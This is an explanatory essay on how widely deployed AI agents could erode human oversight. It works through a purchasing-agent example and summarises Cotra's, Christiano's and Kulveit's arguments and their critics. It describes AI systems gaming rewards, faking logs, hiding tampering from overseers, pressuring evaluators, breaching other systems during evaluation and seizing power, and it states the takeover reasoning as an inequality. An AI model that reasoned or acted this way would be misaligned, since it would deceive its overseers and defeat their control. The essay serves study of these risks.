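# How widely deployed AI agents could gradually erode human oversight of the economy

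## AI agents, feedback and human oversight: the basic terms

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, with little human direction along the way. Companies now give agents real work, and some researchers think that people could gradually lose control over parts of the economy as a result, without any single event that anyone would recognise as the loss. This concern is based on a few ideas from computer science and the study of automation. An imaginary company that hands its purchasing to agents can illustrate all of them.

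The company makes kitchen appliances. Its three human buyers used to place about 2,000 orders a quarter for motors, steel and cardboard. An agent now places them. It reads the stock levels, asks suppliers for quotes, picks one, sends the order and chases the delivery if it is late. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), from the AI developer Anthropic, describes such work as a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts until it finishes the task or needs a person's input.

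Anthropic divides an agent into four components. The model is the trained neural network, a very large set of numbers ("weights") that turns incoming text into decisions. The harness is the set of instructions and limits around the model, such as a rule to ask before spending more than $5,000. Tools are the services the model can use, in this case email, supplier websites and the payment system. The environment is where the agent runs, including the files and networks it can reach. People can tighten or loosen their control of the agent by changing any of the four.

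A trained model is a file, so the company can add a second agent, or a two-hundredth, by running another copy on another computer, whereas it has to recruit and train a fourth human buyer. Each copy can do everything the original could, and reads thousands of pages in the time a person needs for a few. But copies also share their faults. If the model misreads a common clause about minimum quantities, every copy misreads it, possibly at hundreds of companies in the same week. This is a correlated failure, in which many systems make the same error at once because they are copies or share a design. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by a large group of experts, lists correlated failure as a risk of using many agents together but found little evidence of it yet in real use.

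As of December 2026, the best agents can work for days with little help. Anthropic's model Claude spent 11 days, largely on its own, writing the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A UN panel estimates that the length of task agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, according to eWeek's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*. Businesses routinely use agents to write software, and increasingly use them for office work that involves several applications.

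### How a score becomes behaviour

Developers usually train agents to act by reinforcement learning. They let the model attempt a task many times, give each attempt a score (the reward), and then shift the weights slightly so that the actions in high-scoring attempts become more probable. In its simplest version the adjustment is

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(R-b)\sum_{t=1}^{n}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

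Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ for the probability that the model takes action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, $R$ for the score of the whole attempt, $b$ for the average score of comparable attempts, and $\alpha$ for the size of the adjustment. The term with $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction to move the weights to make an action more likely. If $R$ is above $b$, the update makes every action in the attempt more likely, including the bad ones. The designers' goals affect the update only through $R$.

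The choice of score therefore matters a lot. The appliance company wants decent parts from reliable suppliers at a fair price, but that is hard to measure, so it uses quarterly purchasing costs instead. Quarterly cost is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what people want. An agent can lower it by bargaining well, but also by buying motors that fail after fourteen months or by delaying December's orders until January. Training on cost strengthens all three behaviours. Reward-seeking is behaviour aimed at whatever earns a high score, even when users or developers want something else.

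The company may never change the model's weights itself, since most businesses rent their models. But if it keeps whichever set of instructions produced the quarter with the lowest costs and drops the rest, it selects for the same shortcuts by hand.

Now suppose a manager reads the agent's reasons for each order and marks the order good or bad. This is step-by-step feedback, which replaces the single $R$ with a separate score for each action. If the manager asks only whether costs fell this quarter, that is broad feedback, and it contains very little information about any particular order. If the effects of 2,000 orders on cost vary independently, each by a typical amount $\sigma$, their sum varies by about $\sqrt{2000}\,\sigma$, or 45 times as much, so the effect of one bad order of ordinary size is too small to detect in the total. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents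 for long tasks, describes the same difficulty in training, where a single reward at the end becomes sparser and noisier for each step as tasks get longer.

Feedback on each step can teach a model better than feedback on the final result, but it can require a lot of human labelling. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues compared the two using mathematics problems. They trained reward models, which score another model's solutions, and had each one pick the best of 500 candidate answers. The reward models trained on marks for every step did significantly better than those trained on results, whatever the amount of training data, partly because checking only the final answer gives full credit to a solution that reaches the right answer by wrong reasoning. The research used 800,000 human labels for individual steps.

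Uesato and colleagues had reached a less one-sided result in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). Feedback on outcomes was enough when only the final answer mattered, and it needed fewer labels, but sound reasoning required feedback on the steps or something close to it. Their rule of thumb is that feedback on outcomes suits tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success. Quarterly cost is a fairly reliable measure, since an accountant can check it, but it is far from complete. Step-by-step feedback is also easier to give in mathematics, where a line of algebra is right or wrong, than in business, where it may take years to learn whether dropping a second steel supplier was wise.

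### What human oversight consists of

Human oversight is people's ability to see what a system does, judge it, stop or correct it, and reverse its effects in time. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it similarly, as deliberate monitoring and intervention to reduce risk, and measure its effectiveness by how much it reduces the frequency and severity of harm. Under *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission edition), the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to monitor it, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. AI systems used for ordinary purchasing would probably not count as high-risk.

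Each of the four parts can fail while the others hold. The purchasing manager may have a complete log but no time to read it. She may see an order for nickel-plated fasteners but not know whether the price is good. She may know the price is bad but be unable to pause the agent without stopping the production line. Or she may stop the agent too late, a day after a supplier has cut the steel to size. Having a "human in the loop" is therefore weak evidence of effective oversight. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example of a user who approves a high-level plan and so cannot catch an error in the details of one action. But when users are asked to approve every action, Anthropic reports that they sometimes tune out the repeated requests, which is why it introduced approval of whole plans.

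Oversight also gets harder as agents take more actions. Review capacity is the number of agent actions that the available people can properly check in a given time. If checking an order takes six minutes, one buyer can check 80 in an eight-hour day and about 5,000 in a quarter. The company's three buyers can therefore check about 15,000 a quarter, which is more than enough for 2,000 orders. But an agent can place small orders at almost no cost, and if it splits the company's purchases into 60,000 of them, the same three people can check at most 25%. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents as producing streams of tiny, low-stakes actions whose combined consequences can be severe. If people had to review every action, there would be little point in using an agent.

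People also check a machine's output less carefully when it is usually right. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and it can leave a company with a reviewer who reviews very little. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

Still, checking fewer individual orders need not reduce oversight overall. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which catches individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which people study a system's behaviour over days or weeks and then redesign or retrain it. A manager who carefully reviews a sample of 200 orders a month may well know more about her agent than one who clicks "approve" 2,000 times.

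### The laboratory and the outside world

In a laboratory setting, people train and test an AI system where it cannot affect the outside world and where they can inspect, stop and restore it. In deployment, the system's actions affect real people, companies or markets. Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* draws a sharp contrast between the two as part of an argument that AI could one day take power from humans. Four differences between laboratory and deployment matter for the purchasing agent.

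| | Laboratory | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Reach of actions | Orders go to simulated suppliers | Suppliers ship goods and send invoices |
| Quality of feedback | Researchers can examine each step and know what a good order looks like | Managers mostly see costs, delays and complaints |
| Number of copies | Researchers choose how many to run, and no business relies on them | Companies run as many as they find worth paying for |
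| Ease of reversal | Researchers restore a saved version and start again | Contracts, payments and dismissals outlast the agent |

Of these differences, people perhaps most easily underrate how hard it can be to reverse an agent's actions, because switching software off is so simple. Restoring last month's model does not bring back a supplier the agent has since dropped. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal paper, argues that emergency stops and rollbacks may not work for agents that take consequential, irreversible actions.

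The two settings are less distinct than they appear in the table. Cotra treats the division as a simplification and expects developers to keep training their systems on experience from real use. Containment can also fail. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the UN-appointed Independent International Scientific Panel on AI discusses agents that breached Hugging Face's systems while still under evaluation at OpenAI.

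### Active and passive loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) distinguishes between active and passive loss of control over AI. In active loss of control, a system undermines its overseers, for instance by hiding what it is doing or resisting shutdown. A purchasing agent that deleted failed deliveries from the log would be a small example. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or trust the systems so much that they stop checking them. Competition can push people to delegate more than they would otherwise choose to. If a rival's agents buy steel in seconds, a company that waits two days for a manager's signature pays more for its steel.

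Passive loss can occur without bad intentions or a malfunction. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), which applies methods from safety engineering, stresses that a larger system may become dangerous even if each AI in it operates exactly as its developers trained it to. The paper treats speed separately, on a range from a quick, overt takeover to a slow accumulation of weaknesses. Passive loss tends to be slow, though a company could hand over a whole department to AI agents in a weekend.

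Most research has focused on active loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* confines its chapter on loss of control to active scenarios and puts the passive ones in a footnote, and *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) also limits itself to active scenarios. A gradual erosion of oversight across the economy would be mainly passive, so the literature labelled "loss of control" covers it rather thinly. Each kind can also make the other worse. For example, an agent that has learned to hide bad deliveries goes undetected for longer in a company where nobody reads the log.

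### Three claims that need different evidence

Experts disagree about whether "loss of control" has to be permanent. The UN panel defines it as a situation in which humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system, which could be brief. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term only when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the evaluation group Apollo Research, reviewed many definitions, found no consensus, and proposed rating events separately by how severe they are and how hard they are to interrupt. Similar distinctions are useful for slow change, because writers often conflate three claims about it.

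1. **People check less.** This is a claim about behaviour, and fairly easy to test. The evidence would be the share of agent actions that people review, the time they spend on each, and above all the share of planted or known errors that they catch. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that current design makes matters worse, because it leaves nearly the whole burden of oversight to users and wears down their ability to carry it.

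2. **People have less influence.** Here the test is whether outcomes would change if people wanted something else. Checking and influence can come apart. The company's owners may never look at an order and still get what they want by setting budgets and a list of banned suppliers, while a manager who approves everything has checked 2,000 orders and influenced none. Gradual disempowerment is the name for a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them. It is relative if people lose their share of influence but stay well off, and absolute if they lose the means to meet basic needs.

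3. **The loss cannot be reversed.** Evidence for this has to concern the way back: what it would cost to do without the agents, how long it would take, and who would still be able to do the work. If the appliance company switched its agents off for a month and its remaining staff kept the factory supplied, its dependence would be real but reversible. If the former buyers had left the trade and the suppliers had stopped answering the telephone, the company might own the off switch and be unable to afford using it.

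## The argument that control loosens when agents leave the laboratory

In 2022 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra published a simplified story about a company that loses control of a model that has passed all of its safety tests. The story ends with AI systems seizing power. Before that, people keep rewarding an AI system while understanding less and less of what it does, a slower and more ordinary process that could happen even if AI systems never seize power.

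### Cotra's scenario

Cotra imagines a company, Magma, that trains a single model called Alex to do scientific research using an ordinary computer. Alex first learns to predict text and video, then to imitate people using computers. Magma then uses reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks, including mathematics puzzles, games, programming and business advice. People rate much of the work, though they sometimes defer to an automatic measure such as a game score. Cotra calls this method "human feedback on diverse tasks". Developers were already using all its components in 2022, on easier tasks and at a smaller scale.

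The argument rests on three assumptions:

1. Companies race forward. They train the most powerful models they can and do not pause before those models could defeat all of humanity if they tried.
2. Human feedback on diverse tasks scales far. Bigger models and harder tasks are enough to produce systems that advance science on their own, with no new training strategy.
3. Companies make only a basic safety effort. They work hard on everyday behaviour but take just the obvious precautions against a takeover.

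Cotra considered the second plausible enough to explore. Cotra included the first and third to show what would happen without special precautions, not as predictions.

In the laboratory, Alex earns reward when evaluators like what they see, which usually requires doing the job well. But evaluators make mistakes, and Alex can score higher by exploiting those mistakes than by being straightforward. Cotra suggests that Alex might visibly improve the daily efficiency of Magma's supply chain while making it less resilient to rare shortages, a weakness people don't notice. Magma can penalise every trick it discovers, and Alex's everyday behaviour will improve until it passes every safety test Magma can devise. Yet the training still favours whatever scores well over what people intended, a pattern the essay calls "playing the training game". While Alex stays in the laboratory, this does limited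 damage, roughly what a flattering employee might do.

### From many copies to crude rewards

Magma then deploys hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of Alex, with internet access and in some cases money to spend. Each copy processes information many times faster than a person. The copies design better chips, so Magma can run more of them on the same budget. They also improve Magma's products, and the extra income buys more hardware. Some do AI research, which makes every copy more capable. The larger workforce does more of this work, but nothing in this cycle adds human reviewers at the same rate.

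People soon lose track of the details. Cotra compares Magma's researchers to someone from 1700 trying to follow a sped-up film of the next three centuries. A manager might once have been able to judge how many widgets a factory in Tulsa should make this quarter, but after enough changes to the products, machines and suppliers, she can't assess that number by itself. So Magma comes to base its rewards on crude signs, such as whether people seem better off or profits are rising.

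This shift from step-by-step feedback to broad feedback can happen without anyone deciding on it. Suppose the appliance company's three buyers can check 15,000 orders a quarter, and its agents start out placing exactly that many. If the number of orders doubles every quarter, the buyers can check half of them after three months and 0.4% after two years. Doubling the number of buyers would delay this decline by only one quarter. Software that sorts and summarises the orders might help for longer, if the buyers can tell whether the summaries are right. Volume is only part of the difficulty, because a buyer who no longer understands the products can't judge even the orders she checks.

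The last step in the argument concerns Alex's behaviour. In machine learning, a distribution shift occurs when a model has to act in situations that differ systematically from those in its training, as when a system trained on sharp photographs has to recognise blurry ones. Alex learned to score well with judges who understood most of what they saw. Now the judges understand little, but Magma continues to train Alex on their verdicts. Good results still earn reward, but so does altering the records to make results look good, or putting pressure on the people who give the scores.

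Cotra stresses that Alex would be generalising well, since it would be applying what it learned to a new setting. Many safety problems shrink as models get better at understanding what people want from them, but this one would grow. There was already plenty of evidence in 2022 that models find unintended ways to score well, though most examples were harmless and easy to correct.

### What a takeover would need as well

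Control can loosen in this way even if the agents have no ambitions of their own. It does so only when agents are much faster and more numerous than the people who check them, companies profit from using them anyway, and nothing else can check the agents adequately.

A takeover requires more. Cotra argues that Alex could give itself the maximum reward forever if it controlled its own rewards. People can't give it the maximum all the time, because a score that never varied would provide nothing to learn from. So once Alex's copies are powerful enough compared with humanity, an attempt to seize control offers more reward on average than continued cooperation does. The essay makes this argument in words, but it can be written as an inequality. Let the maximum reward be 1, the reward for cooperating $r$, the reward after a failed attempt $f$, and the chance of success $p$. An attempt pays if

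$$p + (1-p)f > r, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad p > \frac{r-f}{1-f}.$$

With $r = 0.9$ and $f = 0$, an attempt is worthwhile once its chance of success exceeds 90%. If Magma punishes failure severely, say with $f = -9$, the threshold rises to 99%, but no finite punishment raises it to 100%. This is why Cotra expects that penalties for failed attempts would mostly teach Alex to be patient.

The inequality applies only to a system that plans ahead to secure its future reward, and it's not obvious that training produces one. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring actions more likely, but that doesn't necessarily make a system plan for reward. Cotra replies that the exact motive matters little, because an AI with almost any other long-term aim would also do better free of human control. A sincere wish to help people is possible too, but training would not particularly favour it, since many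 different motives would lead to the same behaviour in the laboratory.

Even so, the takeover requires agents that have goals beyond their assigned tasks and can cooperate with one another, hide their plans and defeat organised resistance. When a company judges its agents by profit alone, its managers see less than they used to, but that isn't evidence that the agents have these goals or abilities.

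Cotra thought the story was very unlikely to happen in exactly this form. She mainly expected slower progress, more division of labour between models, and no real distinction between using the current model and training the next one. She also thought models nearly as capable as Alex might help people supervise it, but that turning this idea into a workable strategy would be far from easy.

If testers stop finding bad behaviour, either the training has worked or the model has learned to anticipate the tests. Cotra accepts that both sides could cite the same results for years, which makes the takeover claim hard to refute. The claim that control loosens is much easier to test, because it concerns how much and how well people check agents' work.

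### Christiano's two-part account

Three years earlier, in *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had described many AI systems at work throughout companies, police forces and governments, with no single model or company at the centre.

Part I is about the gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are hard to measure. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob find out whether Alice deserves his vote is harder, because there is no quick way to tell which attempts worked. Machine learning widens this gap because it can search through far more strategies than people can, but only for goals that somebody can measure. Christiano expects institutions to use it to pursue proxies, such as reported crimes instead of actual crime, or wealth on paper instead of real control over resources.

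For a while people notice when a proxy goes wrong and correct it. Then the economy becomes too complex for unaided human reasoning, and they have to delegate the correcting as well. They judge the success of the corrections by another measurable result. The argument in Part I depends mainly on this step, because without it people could go on repairing proxies indefinitely.

Perhaps few people would recognise the trouble while it was happening. Investors would still own their companies, but their advisers would manipulate them into believing their money was having the effect they wanted. Most people would be getting richer, and informed observers would disagree about whether things were going well. In the short term, Christiano writes, the forces taking control away from people would look much like corporate lobbying. A state that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

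Part II is about what training selects for. Training tries out enormous numbers of policies, or ways of choosing actions, and keeps the ones that perform well. Some policies might seek influence for its own sake, and these would perform well too, because performing well is a good way to gain influence. Selecting on performance therefore can't separate them from policies that simply do the job. Christiano did not know how common influence-seeking policies would be. Many different goals lead to influence-seeking, whereas the developers' intended goal is a narrow target. On the other hand, training modifies models gradually, and it might arrive at roughly the right behaviour before a model is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

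Once such policies are widespread, removing them requires overseers who understand more than the agents do. The danger becomes acute when society could no longer recover from a correlated failure of its automated systems. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack might push some systems outside the conditions they were trained in, and their failures might then cause others to fail. Humans could also lose control quietly, for example if military leaders issued an order and found that it was not carried out.

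Christiano's version describes a real economy better than the story of Magma does, because it doesn't require agents to leave a laboratory on any particular day. It also works much the same whether an algorithm does the selecting or engineers do, by adjusting an automated company until its results improve. But it is harder to test, because it gives few concrete details about which systems would fail, or when.

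In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano argued that the process becomes irreversible once people have delegated their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees, because they have no other way to get it done and the employees could stop them from reversing the change. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he said that people have a better chance of understanding AI systems if they deploy fewer of them and put more human labour into each. Because copying an AI system costs little, people have an incentive to deploy more systems and put less labour into each.

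### How long the gradual phase might last

Christiano did not necessarily mean Part I as a story about decades of drift, though it reads like one. In the discussion after the essay, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that readers would miss that the story was heading toward AI systems that control military force. Christiano agreed that Part I was misleading in this respect. It describes the last period in which people could still have changed course, and that period might seem short to an onlooker. If alignment failed, Christiano expected a takeover by force to follow perhaps a year or so later. Christiano's median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

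Shulman doubted that the in-between state could last. If people had fairly trustworthy AI, he argued, they would use it to build more trustworthy AI and undo the earlier harm. If they had already lost the power to undo it, they would soon lose nearly everything else.

Both imagined technology accelerating enormously. If growth is slower, institutions might spend much longer only partly in control. But if they are right about the speed, annual economic statistics would be a poor warning system, because the whole gradual phase could fit between two or three releases.

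### Would people notice and stop?

New tools often produce absurd results at first, and people usually notice. An early critic of Part I gave the example of George Dantzig, who in the late 1940s invented the simplex algorithm, a method for finding the best combination of quantities under a set of constraints. Dantzig used it to plan his own diet. The first solution included 500 gallons of vinegar. After he ruled out vinegar, the next included 200 bouillon cubes a day, and after several more rounds he went back to common sense. The critic also asked why there was no sign of the damage Christiano predicted, even though machine learning was already widely used by 2019.

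One reply was that history offers little precedent for the economy described in Part I, where AI is responsible for nearly everything, perhaps over 90%. Another was that Dantzig's algorithm only made recommendations, which a person could ignore. I find the second reply more useful because it shows when correction works.

Dantzig could see at a glance that 500 gallons of vinegar was the wrong answer. A manager would likewise stop an AI purchasing agent that ordered that much, but might not notice one that kept choosing slightly weaker motors.

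In 2021 the researcher Richard Ngo raised a harder problem for Part I, the slowness of feedback in the real world. It would be hard, for example, to train a system on whether a certain kind of extortion leads to an arrest several months later. Developers would more likely train general reasoning on tasks with quick feedback and then apply it to tasks with slow feedback. But Ngo argued that a system general enough to do this should also be able to follow vague instructions about what people want, so there is little reason to expect it to fixate on measurable goals.

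Christiano replied that a system may understand exactly what it is doing while the people who choose it still work by trial and error. If they choose systems that raise profit over 100 days, those systems may then pursue profit over 10,000 days. Good aims might also carry over to long periods, and Christiano thought techniques for achieving this would probably work. But learning to plan further ahead doesn't by itself teach a system to care about things nobody measured. Ngo later stopped fully endorsing the critique, which had misread Christiano as writing about narrow AI. The question about generalisation remains open, and it matters more for what agents would do with their freedom than for whether people can follow their work.

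They also disagreed about competition. Ngo pointed out that big technology companies have huge cash reserves, that governments can punish firms that cause serious harm, and that a company which chases revenue growth too hard may go bankrupt. Christiano thought that organisations with measurable goals would still tend to succeed and so control a growing share of resources. Bankruptcy corrects a company that pursues a proxy, such as revenue growth, at the expense of long-run profit, but it does not prevent harm that is profitable.

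### Do agents need long-term goals?

In late 2022, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman disputed the takeover step in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They distinguish short-term goals, such as designing a bridge that people can evaluate on its merits, from long-term ones, such as setting a company's strategy for the next decade. They argue that a takeover requires AI with long-term goals to be far more useful in key domains than people assisted by short-term AI. They doubt it will be, because the world is chaotic. More computing power improves a weather forecast for next week but hardly helps with one for next year, and they expect it to help little with long-term business strategy too. An AI engineer might therefore easily outperform a human engineer, while an AI chief executive would have a much smaller advantage over a human one, if any.

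Barak and Edelman's other reason concerns training. If each step of a task has a chance $q$ of leading to a dead end, the chance of getting through $H$ steps to a useful reward is $(1-q)^H$. With $q = 1\%$ and 500 steps, that is about 0.7%. So they expected developers to train powerful systems on short-term objectives, which would give the systems no consistent reason to acquire long-term goals. They also cited Swedish army tests in which the heads of large companies scored lower than doctors as a sign that long-range decisions depend less on raw cognitive ability. Christiano pointed out that this is weak evidence because experience and imperfect selection also affect who runs companies.

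Christiano's main reply describes how short tasks could produce long-term goals by accident. Suppose a company rewards an agent for how well its software seems to work in the first hour. Some agents will learn to fake the logs. Weeks later, the company discovers this and trains against it. The agent may then learn not to tamper, or it may learn to avoid only the tampering that people would later discover, which requires looking far ahead. Christiano loosely guessed that there was a 40% chance that tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the methods of the time. In an exchange that appears in *All of boazbarak's Comments + Replies*, Vanessa Kosoy made the related point that selecting for short-term success can produce an agent with long-term aims, much as evolution selected for reproduction and produced people who want many other things.

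Defenders of Barak and Edelman's position answered that an AI that fakes its logs harms the company using it, just as a dishonest accountant would, so the company has good reason to look for the cause. Others compared the problem to climate change, where most of the harm falls on someone else. The better comparison probably depends on the case. Faked logs hurt the company that relies on them, but if an AI purchasing agent gradually weakens a region's small suppliers, the damage may never appear in its owner's accounts.

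Developers could also avoid rewarding outcomes. David Lindner, interviewed on AXRP (2025), described a training method in which an overseer approves each step according to its expected long-term effects, and later results do not affect the reward for earlier steps. This removes the incentive for schemes whose reward would come several steps later, such as tampering with the reward itself. An agent could still win approval by bad means within one step. The method also depends on overseers who can judge the steps, and Cotra expects companies to run short of them.

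Very little of this counts against the claim that control loosens. Barak and Edelman prefer an arrangement in which human leaders take advice from AI and judge it by interpretable measures such as revenue and market share, which are the crude signs in Cotra's story. They add that the AI must explain how each decision would improve the measure. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Cotra similarly recommended that people carry out only those AI plans that make sense to them, and use separate systems for planning and for acting. It is still unclear how much a company would lose by turning down good plans that its managers can't follow.

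In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson objected more generally that Christiano's fear does not fit the large economic literature on principal-agent problems, in which one party relies on another who knows more and wants something different. A twelve-year-old monarch, for instance, is not obviously worse off with cleverer advisers. Stuart Armstrong responded in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* that the standard models assume somebody can enforce contracts. That seems a serious limit on Hanson's argument, since a child monarch can fall back on courts and rival advisers, and Christiano's scenario is about losing those protections. More recently, *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) has used the same theory as a reason for concern, both when people delegate to AI agents and when AI agents delegate to other AI agents.

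### The three assumptions in late 2026

Developers have so far kept building more powerful models, which is consistent with Cotra's first assumption. According to a January 2026 note from the evaluation group METR (2026), the length of tasks AI could complete had grown about sixfold in nine months, doubling every three and a half months. Length here means how long the tasks take humans, not how long an AI can work independently. But Cotra's assumption is about what companies do just before their models could overpower humanity, which nobody has yet observed. A brief pause at a lower level of ability wouldn't show whether the assumption is right.

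The second assumption has held up well. Developers train agents by reinforcement learning on many kinds of task, and agents now work for days and contribute to AI companies' own research. Part of Barak and Edelman's case is therefore out of date, since they wrote when reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games. Their doubts about strategy over years are still untested. The most impressive results also come from an unusually favourable setting. Claude worked on Fermat's Last Theorem largely unsupervised, but this hardly matters because a program can check every line of a formal proof. Companies have no such program to check a decision like dropping a supplier.

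The third assumption is the least accurate today. Researchers now look specifically for AI systems that pursue hidden goals, and *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* cites recent evidence that agents will deceive people. The precautions may not be good enough, given that agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached another company's systems. But this assumption was never very important to the slower loss of control, because a developer can guard carefully against a takeover while its customers judge their purchasing agents by quarterly costs.

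## The argument that people lose influence even if agents obey

Cotra and Christiano both describe agents that learn to pursue the wrong thing. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., January 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy even if every agent does what its owner asks, never falsifies a record and never tries to gain power. This could happen because companies and governments would gradually stop needing people.

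AI researchers call a system aligned with a person if it tries to do what that person wants. In this argument, the word also applies to whole societies. An economy is aligned with people to the extent that it serves their interests, whatever its companies are trying to achieve. On this view, a society could run on perfectly aligned agents and still become less and less aligned with people.

### The six claims

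An introductory profile, 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, lays out the argument as six claims. They don't all have the same kind of support.

1. Large systems such as economies and governments roughly serve human interests. This is an observation. Wars and pollution are big exceptions, but over the long run people have become richer and lived longer.
2. Several things keep these systems roughly on course, including votes, consumer demand and the need for human labour and thinking. All of these clearly exist, but how much each one contributes is open to argument.
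3. Systems that rely less on people will serve people less. This is the central claim. The authors argue for it from incentives and by analogy, since no economy has yet done without most of its workers.
4. AI may beat people to key roles, partly because it follows its instructions more ruthlessly. Agents have begun to take over tasks. The part about ruthlessness is a prediction.
5. If one system stops serving people, others may follow. Rich companies have often influenced governments, though never in a country where companies employed hardly anyone.
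6. People could lose their influence gradually, perhaps for good, and in the extreme case die out. This depends on all the others, and on the assumption that people won't stop the process in time.

### How people steer an economy

People deliberately influence what companies do when they buy one brand of kettle rather than another, or when they organise a strike or a boycott.

People often steer the economy without intending to. The appliance company can't run its factory without several hundred healthy, trained and reasonably willing workers, so it has a reason to pay wages they can live on and to fit guards to its presses. It also makes refrigerators because people with wages want cold food. Even an owner who cared about nobody would do most of these things. Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of alignment implicit, and they think it is a large part of why economies have stayed useful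 to people.

A strike hurts a company only if the company needs the strikers. If agents and robots ran a whole factory, the former workers could still picket, but production would continue. Boycotts would remain effective for longer because companies would still need customers. They too would weaken if a growing part of the economy consisted of companies selling chips, electricity and machinery to one another.

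States that depend on oil revenue are the closest real-world comparison. A government funded by oil depends less on taxpayers and has less reason to listen to them. Norway is an exception, but it was a democracy before it found oil. Its case suggests that already strong institutions can survive the loss of one incentive. It doesn't show how they would cope if companies, armies and tax offices all stopped needing people at about the same time.

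### Four pressures to delegate

People could lose influence over the economy without anyone wanting it. Kulveit and colleagues describe four pressures that would lead companies to hand more decisions to AI agents even if their managers would rather not.

The most familiar reason is competition. One author argued in a later exchange that once software can simulate a meeting in seconds, a company that spends days on a real one won't survive. That is plausible for buying steel, since prices can change while people talk, but much less plausible for choosing the site of a factory that will stand for thirty years, where a week's delay matters very little. The pressure to replace people also depends on the agents deciding at least as well as they do.

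Agents are also cheap to copy, so a company that relies on them can grow without waiting to hire and train skilled buyers. Investors looking for growth will tend to prefer companies that need fewer people.

Gaps in regulation also give employers a reason to replace people with agents. In the United States, an employer pays a payroll tax of 7.65% on most wages and must follow rules on minimum pay, overtime and safety. Agents bring few comparable costs, so the law raises the relative cost of employing people. This looks like the easiest of the four pressures to remove, because a legislature could tax labour less or automated work more.

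The fourth is falling investment in human skills, which can start before the agents are any good. If the appliance company expects to need no buyers in five years, it stops taking trainees now. Students notice and study something else. Five years later the company can't find qualified buyers, partly because it stopped training them, so it uses agents even where it would have preferred a person.

All this makes it likely that companies will let agents decide more, but it doesn't follow that they will let agents own anything. The researcher Tom Davidson makes this point in his critical notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). An owner can compete perfectly well by telling an agent to make as much money as possible and never checking on it, and still keep the money.

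### One industry, from advice to delegation

Suppose ten companies make most of a country's kitchen appliances. At first their agents only give advice. A buyer asks which of three motor suppliers looks most reliable, reads the answer and calls one of them. The companies with the best advice save money. 80,000 Hours stresses that early adopters succeed, which is why their competitors copy them. At this stage, any of the ten could immediately go back to working without agents and would only pay a little more for motors.

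Next the agents prepare the orders and the buyers approve them. Approving takes less skill than buying, so the companies don't replace buyers who retire. A company that wants control back at this point has to give its remaining buyers the time and authority to reject orders. It will be slower than its rivals while it does so, but it still employs people who know what a fair price is and whom to call.

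In the third stage, the agents order without approval, negotiate with the suppliers' own agents, and influence which parts the engineers design next year's ovens around. The directors read a monthly summary. One board decides to keep a local steel mill against the agents' advice, and the company's share price drops because the agents' plan was more profitable. 80,000 Hours describes a board in this position. The directors had the authority to overrule the agents, and the agents complied. But a company that regularly overrules its agents will earn less than the other nine, so the realistic way for people to regain influence is now a rule that binds all ten.

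Ten years later, hardly anyone under forty has ever bought steel. The suppliers have closed their sales offices and quote prices only to software. A law requiring human buyers would have little immediate effect, because there would be nobody to hire. The government could still pay to train people while the agents kept the factories running, and countries have built whole professions from nothing before. But the training would take years and a lot of money, and voters might find the benefit hard to see.

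The agents did as they were told at every stage. No industry is known to have gone through the whole sequence, though there are signs of its middle part. *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that an MIT study of more than 20 companies found employees moving into supervisory roles. The article describes a broader loss of influence as a possible future that nobody has measured. Employees would also move into supervision if the technology were working well and people remained in charge, so the shift is weak evidence of whether people are losing influence.

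### Losing a share and losing a living

Relative disempowerment, in which people's share of influence shrinks, could lead to absolute disempowerment, in which they can't meet their basic needs.

Suppose people decide how to spend $95 of every $100 in an economy, and AI-run companies that reinvest everything they earn decide how to spend the other $5. People's spending grows 2% a year, and the companies' spending grows 20%. After 20 years, people spend 49% more than at the start, but their share of total spending has fallen from 95% to 42%.

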